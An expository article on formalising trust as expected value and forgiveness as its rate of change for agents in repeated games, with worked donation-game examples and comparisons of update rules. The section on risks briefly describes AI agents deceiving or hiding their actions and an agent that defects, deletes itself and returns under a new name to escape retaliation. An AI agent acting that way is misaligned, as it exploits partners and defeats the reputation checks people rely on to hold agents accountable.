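# Trust as expected value and forgiveness as its rate of change in multi-agent systems

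## Repeated interactions and why agents need a measure of trust

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that share an environment and affect one another's results. Agents may be people, firms, robots or programs. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, uses the usual definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment, builds an internal representation of it and acts to pursue its goals. People rely on trust when they decide whether to deal with someone, and on forgiveness when they decide what to do after a deal has gone badly. An artificial agent that meets the same partners repeatedly faces the same decisions, and it needs both notions in a form it can compute.

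One proposal treats trust as the value an agent expects from dealing with a partner, and forgiveness as the rate at which that expectation changes. These definitions are not standard. Whether they can support cooperation depends on some elementary game theory, starting with why two self-interested agents find it hard to cooperate.

### The donation game

Suppose one software agent sells translations and another sells fact-checks. Every day each orders one job from the other at equal prices, so the payments cancel. A careful job takes the seller 1 unit of computing and is worth 3 units to the buyer. A careless job takes no computing and is worth nothing. Neither agent can see the quality of the other's work until it has delivered its own.

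This arrangement is a donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe as the most basic model of reciprocity. Each player either cooperates, paying a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. The benefit is larger than the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's payoffs are:

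| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the two agents meet only once. Defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner defects. Either way, defecting is better by 1 because it saves the cost of cooperating. The partner can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

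The game is a simple social dilemma, a situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later. This benefits the user, but everyone is worse off once every assistant does it.

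### What the prospect of future rounds changes

When agents interact repeatedly, one that defects now may meet defection in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the weight of future payoffs, which game theorists express as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on.

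The same number, δ, can also be the probability of another round, with no change to the arithmetic. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), AI agents play repeated games that continue after each round with probability δ. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this probability the "shadow of the future", a concept that *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* traces to earlier work by Shubik. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average.

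Now let the partner be as unforgiving as possible. It cooperates as long as both sides always have, and after a single defection it defects forever. The name for this strategy is grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner gets 2 in every round:

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

An agent that defects now gets 3 today. From tomorrow on the partner always defects, the best available reply is to defect as well, and the payoff is 0 in every later round. The total is 3. Cooperating is at least as good when

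$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

With b and c in place of the numbers, the comparison is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to **δ ≥ c/b**. Delaying defection gains nothing, because an agent that has cooperated up to round twenty faces the same comparison there. The threat is also believable, because once both players expect defection, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) makes this point for the wider family of games that includes the donation game.

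The threshold of one third, an average of one and a half rounds, is low because the example gives cooperation a large benefit relative to its cost. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20, against 3 for defecting. At δ = 0.2, it is worth only 2.5, so defecting is better. Many real opportunities for cooperation have benefit-to-cost ratios between one and two, according to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec and colleagues, 2023). If a careful job were worth only 1.2 units to the buyer, δ would have to reach about 0.83, or six expected rounds.

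Cooperation also requires that the number of rounds be open-ended. In a contract for exactly thirty days, nothing follows day thirty, so both agents defect then. Cooperating on day twenty-nine therefore can't secure cooperation on day thirty, so both defect on day twenty-nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a donation game and then has language-model agents play it. For the open-ended version, the paper derives the same condition, δ ≥ c/b, from a different mechanism. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so the victim of a defection can't retaliate. Instead, the defector loses the cooperation of others who learn what it did.

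### An agent does not know what its partner will do

The condition δ ≥ c/b assumes that the agent *knows* its partner is playing grim trigger. A pair of agents that always defect is just as stable, however large δ is, because either agent would get −1 by cooperating alone. So when the condition holds, cooperation can last once it exists, but a particular partner may still not cooperate.

A small extension of the example makes the difference concrete. Let a new partner play grim trigger with probability p and always defect otherwise. The agent can open by cooperating, carry on if the partner did the same, and defect for good if it did not. That yields 2/(1 − δ) with probability p, and −1 with probability 1 − p. Opening with defection yields 3 from a grim-trigger partner and 0 from the other kind, or 3p on average. Cooperation is the better opening when

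$$p \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}.$$

At δ = 0.9, the agent should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 6 per cent chance that its partner is a cooperator. At δ = 0.5, it needs a chance of at least 50 per cent, and at δ = 1/3, where the original condition is only just met, it needs to be certain. The shorter the expected relationship, the more the agent's choice depends on its estimate of the partner, which the payoff table does not provide.

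In practice, noise slows an agent's efforts to learn from experience whether to trust a partner. Noise means mistakes in carrying out an action or in observing one. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, calls mistakes in carrying out an action "trembling hands". An example is a translation job that times out halfway. A mistake in observation occurs when an automatic quality check flags a good translation as bad.

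Grim trigger works very badly under these conditions. Suppose that two players using it each fail to deliver in 5 per cent of the rounds in which they mean to cooperate, and that both notice every failure. The probability that neither fails in a given round is 0.95², or about 0.90, so the first failure comes on average around the tenth round and ends cooperation forever. Because δ × 0.95² replaces δ in the condition for cooperating, the minimum δ at which cooperating is worthwhile rises only from 0.33 to 0.37. But the value of the relationship falls sharply. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 200 to each player without noise and about 18 with a 5 per cent failure rate.

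Strategies that sometimes cooperate after a defection can restore cooperation, but they can also be too forgiving. In Nowak's simulations of evolving populations, with a cost of 0.95 for a benefit of 1, the population swings between cooperation and defection, and cooperation typically breaks down after the reciprocating strategies drift toward too much leniency. An agent therefore needs some control over how far and how fast it returns to cooperation after a bad round.

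An agent that does careful work and gets nothing back receives −1 whether its partner slipped or defected deliberately, so it cannot tell which happened from that round alone. But it can average the partner's past returns. A partner that has returned 2 in nine rounds and −1 in one has been worth 1.7 a round, while one that has returned 2 twice and −1 eight times has been worth −0.4. The agent can keep working with the first and drop the second without knowing their motives. A plain average, though, ignores when each return occurred. After ten rounds, a single slip in round three and a change of policy in round ten both give 1.7, but they call for different responses in round eleven.

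For now, a software agent has to judge another by past outcomes, either its own or those that others report. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent could in theory find out how another will behave by reading its code, or by running a copy of it on test cases, before dealing with it. But this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications when they wrote.

### Why trust among AI agents counts as a risk

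In their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, Hammond and colleagues list "commitment and trust" as one of seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. When a good outcome requires joint action, the agents lose it if they cannot rely on one of them to do its part, whether because of its incentives or its incompetence. According to the report, groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets by early 2025, though such groups were still relatively rare.

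Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to attract little trust by default. Such agents can persuade, deceive and hide what they are doing, and people can deploy them remotely and easily create or delete them. Easy creation and deletion undermine the derivation of c/b, because grim trigger deters only an agent that its partner will recognise when they next meet. An agent that can take its 3 units, disappear and return under a new name escapes the punishment and can collect 3 again. This is one reason Hammond and colleagues favour unique identifiers for AI agents, which others could use to build a reputation system.

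Binding commitments are the obvious alternative to measuring trust. If the translating agent could irrevocably commit to careful work, its customer would not need to estimate anything. But binding commitments also make threats credible. In one of the report's examples, ransomware works better when the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment. This makes ways of building trust without binding commitments attractive, even if they are less certain.

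The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists the ability to assess others' trustworthiness and the agent's discount factor among the agent properties that researchers should measure. It also warns that toy experiments with current language models are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings, partly because the models react to irrelevant changes of wording and the classic games are probably in their training data. This warning applies to everything built on the donation game, which is better suited to making a definition exact and finding where it fails.

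### The two definitions in words

**Trust** is the value that one agent, the truster, currently expects to gain or lose in its next interaction with a given partner, compared with not interacting. The truster uses it to decide whether to interact now, since it expects to come out ahead if trust is positive and to do better by staying away if trust is negative. Because trust is in the same units as the payoffs, the truster can also compare partners, or weigh its trust against the effort of checking the work. Other definitions treat trust as a probability or a willingness to be vulnerable. Under the definition used here, the cause of a loss doesn't matter, so a partner that cheats in one job out of five earns the same trust as one that botches one job out of five, if the losses are the same.

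This measure of trust covers a single interaction, so it can explain why a partner is worth meeting but not why an agent should treat that partner well. Even an agent with a very high expectation of its partner would gain 1 by defecting in the coming round. The reason to treat the partner well comes from δ and from what the partner will do later.

**Forgiveness** is the rate at which trust changes. It determines how a relationship recovers after a violation, which is any action by the partner, intentional or mistaken, that gives the truster less than it expected. Two agents may have the same low trust in a supplier today but differ in forgiveness, so that one returns to its old level of trust after three good jobs and the other after thirty. A grim-trigger player that has suffered a defection has a forgiveness rate of zero, since nothing the partner does afterwards changes what the player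 expects.

Defining forgiveness as the rate of change of trust leaves out much of what people mean by the word, such as giving up resentment or deciding to pardon somebody. The definition also covers losses of trust. The rate is negative just after a betrayal, and if an agent's trust collapses quickly, the rate is large in magnitude even though nobody would ordinarily call that agent forgiving.

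## Trust as the expected value of dealing with another agent

The definition of trust fits into a short formula:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\,v \mid h, x, a\,]$$

Here v is what the truster gains or loses in its next interaction with the partner, and not interacting counts as 0. E is the expectation, the sum of each possible value of v multiplied by its probability. The vertical bar means "given". The probabilities depend on the history h of the two agents' dealings, the context x (such as the type of job and any contract in force), and the action a that the truster plans to take.

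In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a truster that cooperates ends up with 2 if the partner cooperates too, and with −1 if the partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then

$$V = 2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

Trust is positive only when p exceeds 1/3. For other payoffs, V = bp − c, which is positive when p > c/b. The ratio c/b was also the lowest δ at which cooperation could last against grim trigger. This calculation ignores future rounds, so here c/b is the probability of cooperation above which the truster expects to gain from a single round.

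The formula should include the truster's own action, a, because a truster can expect more from the same partner by defecting than by cooperating. A truster that plans to defect gets 3 or 0, so its V is 3p, which is never negative. If the formula left out a, an agent about to exploit a gullible partner would count as trusting it more than an agent about to do careful work for it. It is therefore sensible to calculate V for a truster that cooperates.

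The probability p that a partner cooperates depends on history and context. With a grim-trigger partner, p falls from 1 to 0 once the truster has defected. A translator may be careful with menus but not with contracts, in which case the truster needs a separate expected value V for each.

### Three meanings of a good expectation

A looser version of the definition is that an agent trusts the partners with which it expects positive-value interactions. That wording can refer to any of these quantities:

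- the average value of an interaction, gains minus losses, which is V
- the probability that an interaction has a positive value
- the expected number of positive-value interactions still to come

In the donation game the choice matters little, because all three rise with p and so rank partners in the same order, as long as the truster expects to meet each partner equally often. They can still differ on whether a particular partner is worth dealing with. When p is 0.4, the truster loses 1 unit in most rounds, but V is 0.2, so the partner is worth dealing with.

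Uneven payoffs pull the three apart. Partner A yields +1 in 95 per cent of cases and −30 in 5 per cent. It might be a payments agent that saves a small fee each time and occasionally sends the money to the wrong account. Partner B yields +10 in 30 per cent of cases and −1 in 70 per cent, like a research agent whose searches usually find nothing. If the truster expects ten more interactions with each, the figures are:

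| | Partner A | Partner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value of an interaction | −0.55 | 2.3 |
| Probability of a positive value | 95% | 30% |
| Expected positive interactions in ten | 9.5 | 3 |
| Expected total over ten | −5.5 | 23 |

Average value favours B, while the other two measures favour A. The count of positive interactions also depends on how long each relationship will last. If forty interactions with B remained, 12 would be expected to be positive, and B would overtake A. The count also leaves out losses. On average, a hundred dealings with A bring the truster 95 successes but a net loss of 55 units.

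Average value is the right quantity for deciding whether to deal with a partner next time, which of two partners to choose, or how much an introduction is worth (up to 2.3 for a single job from B). Probability suits decisions where only success or failure matters. An agent that must earn 1 unit today or lose its server should go to A, because B would leave it short 70 per cent of the time. The count helps with planning, such as when an agent is considering a custom interface that saves the same amount on every successful job.

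None of these fits the decision to start a relationship with a stranger. At δ = 0.9, a 6 per cent chance that the partner plays grim trigger rather than always defecting was enough to make cooperation the better opening. If the chance is 20 per cent, cooperating until the first defection is worth 3.2 on average, even though V is −0.4. So an agent shouldn't automatically refuse a partner whose V is below zero. It needs a trust threshold, θ, the level of trust below which it stops cooperating, and θ can sensibly be negative for strangers it may meet again.

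### Earlier definitions

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed that trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will do something beneficial, or at least harmless, to consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote this definition to argue against it. Gambetta's trust is a probability, so it corresponds to p rather than V, and the threshold for cooperation depends on the case. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes Gambetta's explanation that the threshold rises when misplaced trust would do more harm than holding back, as it would for a soldier who walks about in view of the enemy, relying on an unspoken truce.

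Expected value makes the height of the bar exact. If success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, V is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For the donation game this gives 1/3 again. For partner A it gives 30/31, or about 97 per cent, so A's 95 per cent is slightly too low. For partner B it gives 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and B is well above that.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch had earlier reserved the word "trust" for cases in which the truster stands to lose more than it could gain. By that definition, dealing with A would involve trust, but dealing with B or playing the donation game would not. Defining trust as V drops this restriction, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call arbitrary because people also need some trust to take small risks.

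PosoMAS's *Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, part of a guide to designing such systems, quotes Mui and colleagues' definition of trust as "a subjective expectation an agent has about another's future behaviour", formed from past encounters. This definition includes the history that V depends on but leaves out payoffs. A truster that is certain its partner will defect has a precise expectation but no reason to deal with that partner. PosoMAS itself comes closer to V when it describes a trust value as a number for the potential utility of an interaction. It also notes that agents meet strangers with some initial trust, which experience gradually replaces. V needs such a starting value too, because h is empty at a first meeting.

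Marsh's thesis is the closest ancestor, since it gave artificial agents a formula for trust and a rule for acting on it. His scale runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including 1. He excludes 1 because an agent that trusts blindly no longer considers its partner at all, and to him trust implies consideration. Trust in a particular situation is

$$\text{situational trust} = \text{utility} \times \text{importance} \times \text{general trust},$$

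where general trust is an estimate from past dealings. A realist takes the average of its past trust values, an optimist the highest and a pessimist the lowest. The agent cooperates if situational trust is above a cooperation threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \text{general trust}} \times \text{importance}.$$

Marsh works through cases in which two agents each have a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone. In one the potential helper is a friend, and in the other the agent has little trust in the helper:

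| | Friend | Less trusted helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Importance | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| General trust | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Situational trust | 0.252 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risk | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Perceived competence | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.150 | 0.243 |
| Decision | Cooperate | Refuse |

For the friend, Marsh then halves the threshold to about 0.075, because the two agents expect to keep doing each other favours. Lowering θ for partners the truster will meet again has much the same effect.

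Marsh's rule puts the possible gain on one side of the comparison and the risk on the other, each on a scale that the designer chooses. One problem is that importance multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and any importance above zero would have led to the same two decisions. The form of the threshold is also hard to justify. In eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of his later textbook, Marsh leaves general trust out of the denominator. For the same friend and furniture, the threshold then becomes 0.4/0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.286, which is above 0.252, so the agent refuses help that it accepted under the 1994 formula.

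Marsh acknowledges that the formula also mishandles negative numbers. If an agent's trust in its partner is −0.5, the situation's utility is −0.5 and its importance is 1, their product is a situational trust of +0.25. V avoids this problem because an average of losses is a loss. However, V requires the truster to state every gain and loss in a common unit, which is easy in a donation game but can be very hard elsewhere. Marsh's agents can get by with rough scores.

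Researchers who study organisations often define trust as a willingness. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998) similarly define it as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) quote the 1995 definition but treat trust itself as a belief about how trustworthy the partner is.

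Agents with the same belief about a partner may differ in their willingness to deal with it. If two agents both expect 0.5 from a partner, the one with θ = 0 will deal with it and the one with θ = 1 will not. They trust the partner equally under the expected-value definition, but only the first trusts it under Rousseau's. In *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the textbook, Marsh accommodates both definitions by treating the estimate as a matter of degree and the decision to trust as yes or no. In the notation used for V, the truster accepts vulnerability when V is at least θ and v could turn out negative.

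### Competence and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, argue that trust consists of beliefs about the partner, and that reducing trust to a single probability loses those beliefs. A truster believes that the partner is able to do the job, intends to do it and will not change its mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of these beliefs and of the belief that the partner will have the opportunity to do the job, assuming that the beliefs are independent.

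Two translators show why the parts matter. One always tries but produces a good text only 60 per cent of the time. The other always succeeds when it tries, but it tries only 60 per cent of the time. In the donation game V is 0.8 for both. The truster can supply a glossary at a cost of 0.3, which would raise the struggling translator's success rate to 90 per cent and do nothing for the lazy one. With the glossary, V rises to 1.4 for the struggling translator and falls to 0.5 for the lazy one. A truster that has stored only the 0.8 can't tell which translator to give the glossary to.

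The best reply is that V already depends on the truster's action, and supplying a glossary is an action, so the two translators have the same V only when the truster doesn't supply one. The truster then uses competence and willingness to predict V in cases it hasn't yet tried. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) treats them similarly, turning Castelfranchi and Falcone's concepts into a formal logic in which trust is an expectation weighted by the truster's beliefs, with separate operators for competence and disposition.

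A game from their paper illustrates this. Alice can give 10 dollars to Bob, who turns their combined 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares equally or keeps everything. Alice gains 10 or loses 10, so V = 20p − 10, and she should invest if the chance of sharing is above one half. Here p depends only on Bob's disposition, because his investment is guaranteed to succeed. At a 60 per cent chance of sharing, V is 2. If the investment worked only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lost everything, p would fall to 0.48 and V to −0.4. Alice's beliefs about Bob's disposition and about the investment's chance of success both affect her decision through V.

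This reply concedes that an agent needs some model of why its partner succeeds or fails, or it will have to relearn V whenever conditions change. Castelfranchi and Falcone also agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust is only subjective probability, the word is redundant. V is ordinary expected value applied to one partner, so in that sense it adds nothing to decision theory. In practice, it gives an agent a running figure for each partner that the agent can compare and revise.

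### Coerced partners and lucky ones

A partner that delivers 95 per cent of the time because a platform would otherwise fine it has the same V, 1.85, as one that delivers as often because it wants to. Few people would say they trust the first in the way they trust the second. Centeio Jorge and colleagues adopt a model from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in which trustworthiness includes benevolence, meaning that the partner wants to do the truster good apart from any selfish motive. The coerced partner may have no benevolence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives, as one standard view, that trust involves optimism that the other will take care of things as entrusted, which is different from optimism that a fine will work.

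The context x accounts for part of this. If the coerced partner would cooperate only 20 per cent of the time without the fine, its V is 1.85 with the fine and −0.4 without it, while the willing partner's V stays at 1.85. The difference shows how much of the truster's expectation depends on coercion. Castelfranchi and Falcone make a similar distinction between internal trust, in the partner's own abilities and motives, and external trust, in the circumstances. They count both as trust. In their account, contracts and surveillance support the external kind, and a safe environment reduces how much internal trust an agent needs.

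The reply works only if the truster has some evidence about what a partner does when no fine applies. If it has seen both partners only under threat of a fine, it may give them the same V for an unsupervised job and be badly wrong about one of them. The expected-value definition also leaves out the difference between trusting somebody and merely relying on them, as one relies on a rope, which matters to many philosophers. A truster can be disappointed under this definition but has no separate notion of betrayal.

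Luck is easier to deal with in principle, because V is the expected value of the next interaction, not the average of past ones. Partner A has a 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent, chance of doing thirteen good jobs in a row, so more than half of all trusters that deal with A thirteen times will see an average of exactly +1, even though A's true value to them is −0.55. B's record often errs the other way, since about a quarter of trusters will see a loss in each of its first four jobs.

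A truster that knows a payments agent could lose it 30 units will not accept thirteen clean jobs as proof of safety. The chance that a partner as risky as A completes every job without a loss falls below 5 per cent only after 59 jobs. But the truster has to think of the possible loss itself, because a clean record contains no sign of it.

### What one number leaves out

The forum post *Trust is Neither Scalar Nor a Snapshot* gives everyday examples of trust that depends on context: people may trust a friend with a secret but not with financial advice. Marsh would let his brother drive him to the airport but not fly the plane. These examples rule out a single number for each partner, but since V depends on x, an agent can still keep a number for each partner and type of job. Each number then rests on less evidence. If ten past jobs are spread evenly over five types, the agent has only two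 of each, so it has to use evidence from similar cases, as Marsh's agents do when they average over situations like the present one.

A single number also leaves out uncertainty. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg emphasise that somebody deciding whether to trust can only roughly estimate the probability of reciprocation. In the donation game, a partner with three good jobs out of five and one with 300 out of 500 both average 0.8. The standard error of that average, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, is about 0.66 for the short record and 0.07 for the long one.

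A truster that cares only about its average gain from the next interaction can ignore how unsure it is of p. Because V = 3p − 1 is linear in p, putting its best estimate of p into the formula gives the correct expected value. That estimate may still depend on the length of the record, because five jobs should move an agent less far from its initial trust than 500 do.

Over several interactions, though, uncertainty can change the decision. V is −0.4 both for the stranger with a 20 per cent chance of being a grim-trigger player and for a partner known to cooperate at random in 20 per cent of rounds. If the truster cooperates until the first defection and then leaves, the stranger is worth 3.2 at δ = 0.9 and the random partner −0.49. The values differ because the truster learns the stranger's type in the first round, whereas cooperation from the random partner doesn't help predict its next move.

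Rare large losses need separate treatment. If A's good jobs brought in 2 units instead of 1, its V would rise to 0.4. But a truster with only 20 units in reserve could not cover a loss of 30 in any of its first five jobs, and the chance of at least one such loss in those five jobs is about 23 per cent. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes an "acceptable damage" limit, beyond which the agent refuses to risk a loss whatever the odds or the possible reward. An agent that uses V can apply the same limit before it considers the average.

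Some replace the single number with a measure of predictability, which works less well because, as the forum poster concedes in a comment, you can be nearly certain that somebody will harm you. A partner that always defects is perfectly predictable and has a V of −1. The poster would prefer a distribution over the partner's possible future behaviour, with the good and bad regions marked. If those regions are marked with payoffs, V is the average payoff over the distribution, so an agent can keep the whole distribution and still use V to choose.

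The definition can therefore guide cooperation only if each value of V is specific to one partner, one context and one action the truster intends to take, and if the truster knows how much evidence supports that value.

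## How trust is updated after each interaction

An agent that uses V has to revise it after each outcome, using an update rule, which is a formula that computes new trust from old trust and the latest outcome. Two types of rule are common. In the first, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. In the second, the truster counts good and bad outcomes and uses the totals to estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate. Given the same history, the two types can lead to opposite decisions about a long-standing partner.

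### The fixed-rate rule

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(v - V)$$

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old V. The difference v − V is what the truster got minus what it expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of this difference added to V.

Suppose a truster always cooperates in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and starts with V = 2 and α = 0.2. If the partner defects, v is −1 and the gap is −3, so V falls by 0.6 to 1.4. If the partner cooperates from then on, V rises to 1.52, 1.62 and 1.69 over the next three rounds. Each cooperation closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap, so trust recovers half of what it lost in about 3.1 rounds.

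Under this rule, V is a weighted average in which recent outcomes count most. The latest outcome has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent, and the one before that 12.8 per cent. A plain average of ten rounds with one defection is 1.7 regardless of when the defection happened. Starting from V = 2, the fixed-rate rule gives 1.87 if the defection happened in round three and 1.4 if it happened in round ten.

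The rule is familiar from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues (2002), in *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt*, used a version called Q-learning, which keeps a value Q for each action a in each situation s:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(R + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

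Here R is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation and δ is the discount factor. Setting δ to 0 gives the fixed-rate rule, with a separate value for each action. A positive δ adds the value of the best continuation, so Q estimates the value of the rest of the relationship rather than only the next interaction, as V does.

In the stag hunt, players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3, so cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. By the end of 500 rounds, the learner always cooperated with a partner that copied its previous move, and always defected against one that always defected. It took almost all 500 rounds to settle into cooperation when it remembered only the last round, and about 180 when it remembered the last four. Both are far too slow at δ = 0.9, where a relationship lasts ten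 rounds on average.

Fang and colleagues started the learning rate at 0.999954 and let it shrink very slowly, so at first each new result almost entirely replaced the old estimate. That can work when opponents follow a fixed strategy without mistakes. With noise, a truster with a learning rate near 1 would lower its estimate from V = 2 to about −1 after a single slip.

A lower learning rate makes trust steadier but slower to react. Suppose a partner cooperates at random in 90 per cent of rounds, so its true V is 1.7. The truster's estimate keeps fluctuating around 1.7, however long the relationship lasts, because each new outcome moves the estimate by the same share of the gap between them. The last column below gives the standard deviation of these fluctuations.

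| Learning rate α | Rounds to recover half of a loss | Straight defections that take V from 2 to below 0 | Typical error with the 90% cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 22 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.52 |

The rule uses the same α for gains and losses. Some models use separate rates, including the one in *In Trust We Survive* (2026) and Marsh's model of optimists and pessimists, described in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016).

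### The Beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a counting rule for online commerce. If a partner has produced r good outcomes and s bad ones, the estimated probability that it cooperates next time is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The extra 1 and 2 come from the model's uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, and the formula gives its mean. The prior has the same effect as one good and one bad outcome already seen, so the estimate of p for a stranger starts at 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail also allow fractional outcomes, such as half good and half bad for a partly satisfactory job, and they combine several agents' reports by adding the counts.

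After ten cooperations, p is 11/12, and one defection lowers it to 11/13. In the donation game, where trust is V = 3p − 1, this lowers V from 1.75 to 1.54. After 100 cooperations, the same defection lowers p only from 0.990 to 0.981, and V from 1.97 to 1.94. The fixed-rate rule with α = 0.2 would lower V by about 0.6 in either case.

The two rules are closer than they look. With n earlier outcomes, some algebra turns the Beta model's update into

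$$V \leftarrow V + \frac{1}{n+3}\,(v - V).$$

This is the fixed-rate rule with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The rate is 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/13 after ten outcomes and 1/103 after a hundred.

A partner with a long record therefore has difficulty changing the truster's mind. If a partner has defected ten times in a row from the start, five cooperations bring p back above 1/3, the point at which V becomes positive. After 100 straight defections, it takes 50 cooperations. A partner that has cooperated 100 times can then defect 201 times in a row without making V negative. V is positive exactly when 2r − s + 1 is positive, and 2r − s is the truster's total payoff so far. A truster that stays as long as V is positive will therefore keep cooperating until the partner has taken back everything the truster had gained.

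### Forgetting old outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. The truster multiplies both counts by λ before it adds each new outcome. At λ = 0.9, an outcome from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The truster needs to store only the two running counts.

The table compares the three rules for a truster that starts at V = 0.5.

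| Rule | Cooperations that make V positive after 10 defections | The same after 100 defections | Defections that make V negative after 100 cooperations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate, α = 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Beta, no forgetting | 5 | 50 | 202 |
| Beta, λ = 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Jøsang and Ismail give an example of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, p ends at 0.5. In the donation game, that would leave V at 0.5, so the truster would keep dealing with a partner that had just defected 25 times in a row. With λ = 0.9, p ends at about 0.14 and V at −0.58.

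Forgetting makes the estimate noisier. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows this with a much stronger factor, λ = 0.5. After five successes, the Beta model predicts another success with probability 0.86 without forgetting and 0.75 with it. One failure then lowers the probability to 0.75 without forgetting and to just under 0.5 with it. The larger drop is an overreaction if the failure was a timeout.

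Forgetting also limits how much evidence a truster can accumulate. At λ = 0.9 the two counts together can never exceed 10, so p can be at most 11/12 and V at most 1.75, even if the partner has never defected. At λ = 0, where only the last outcome counts, the limit on p is 2/3. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), which applies the same model to an agent's beliefs about propositions, calls this an "adaptability-certainty trade-off".

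Once the counts have reached their limit, the Beta model with forgetting is almost the same as a fixed-rate rule with α = 1 − λ. They differ only because the uniform prior never fades and so keeps pulling p slightly towards 0.5.

### Partners that change and partners that don't

If a partner's conduct is fixed, the truster should weigh all past outcomes equally. The truster is estimating a single unknown parameter, p, and old outcomes are as informative about it as recent ones, so forgetting them discards evidence.

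If a partner's behaviour changes, recent outcomes can be more informative than older ones, but only if the changes are infrequent. ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated the Beta model's error for a partner with four hidden modes, in which it succeeds 100, 70, 30 or 0 per cent of the time. After each interaction, the partner stays in its current mode with some probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. A suitable amount of forgetting reduces the error when the partner usually stays in its mode, but it is best not to forget at all when the partner stays less than half the time. In that case the partner has probably changed modes before the next interaction, so its long-run average is a better forecast than its latest behaviour.

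Choosing λ is difficult. ElSalamouny and colleagues found that the error is very sensitive to λ when partners stay in the same mode more than 90 per cent of the time. They mention Buchegger and Le Boudec's suggestion to set λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which a partner's conduct stays constant. This gives 0.9 for ten interactions and 0.99 for a hundred, but the suggestion doesn't include a method for estimating m.

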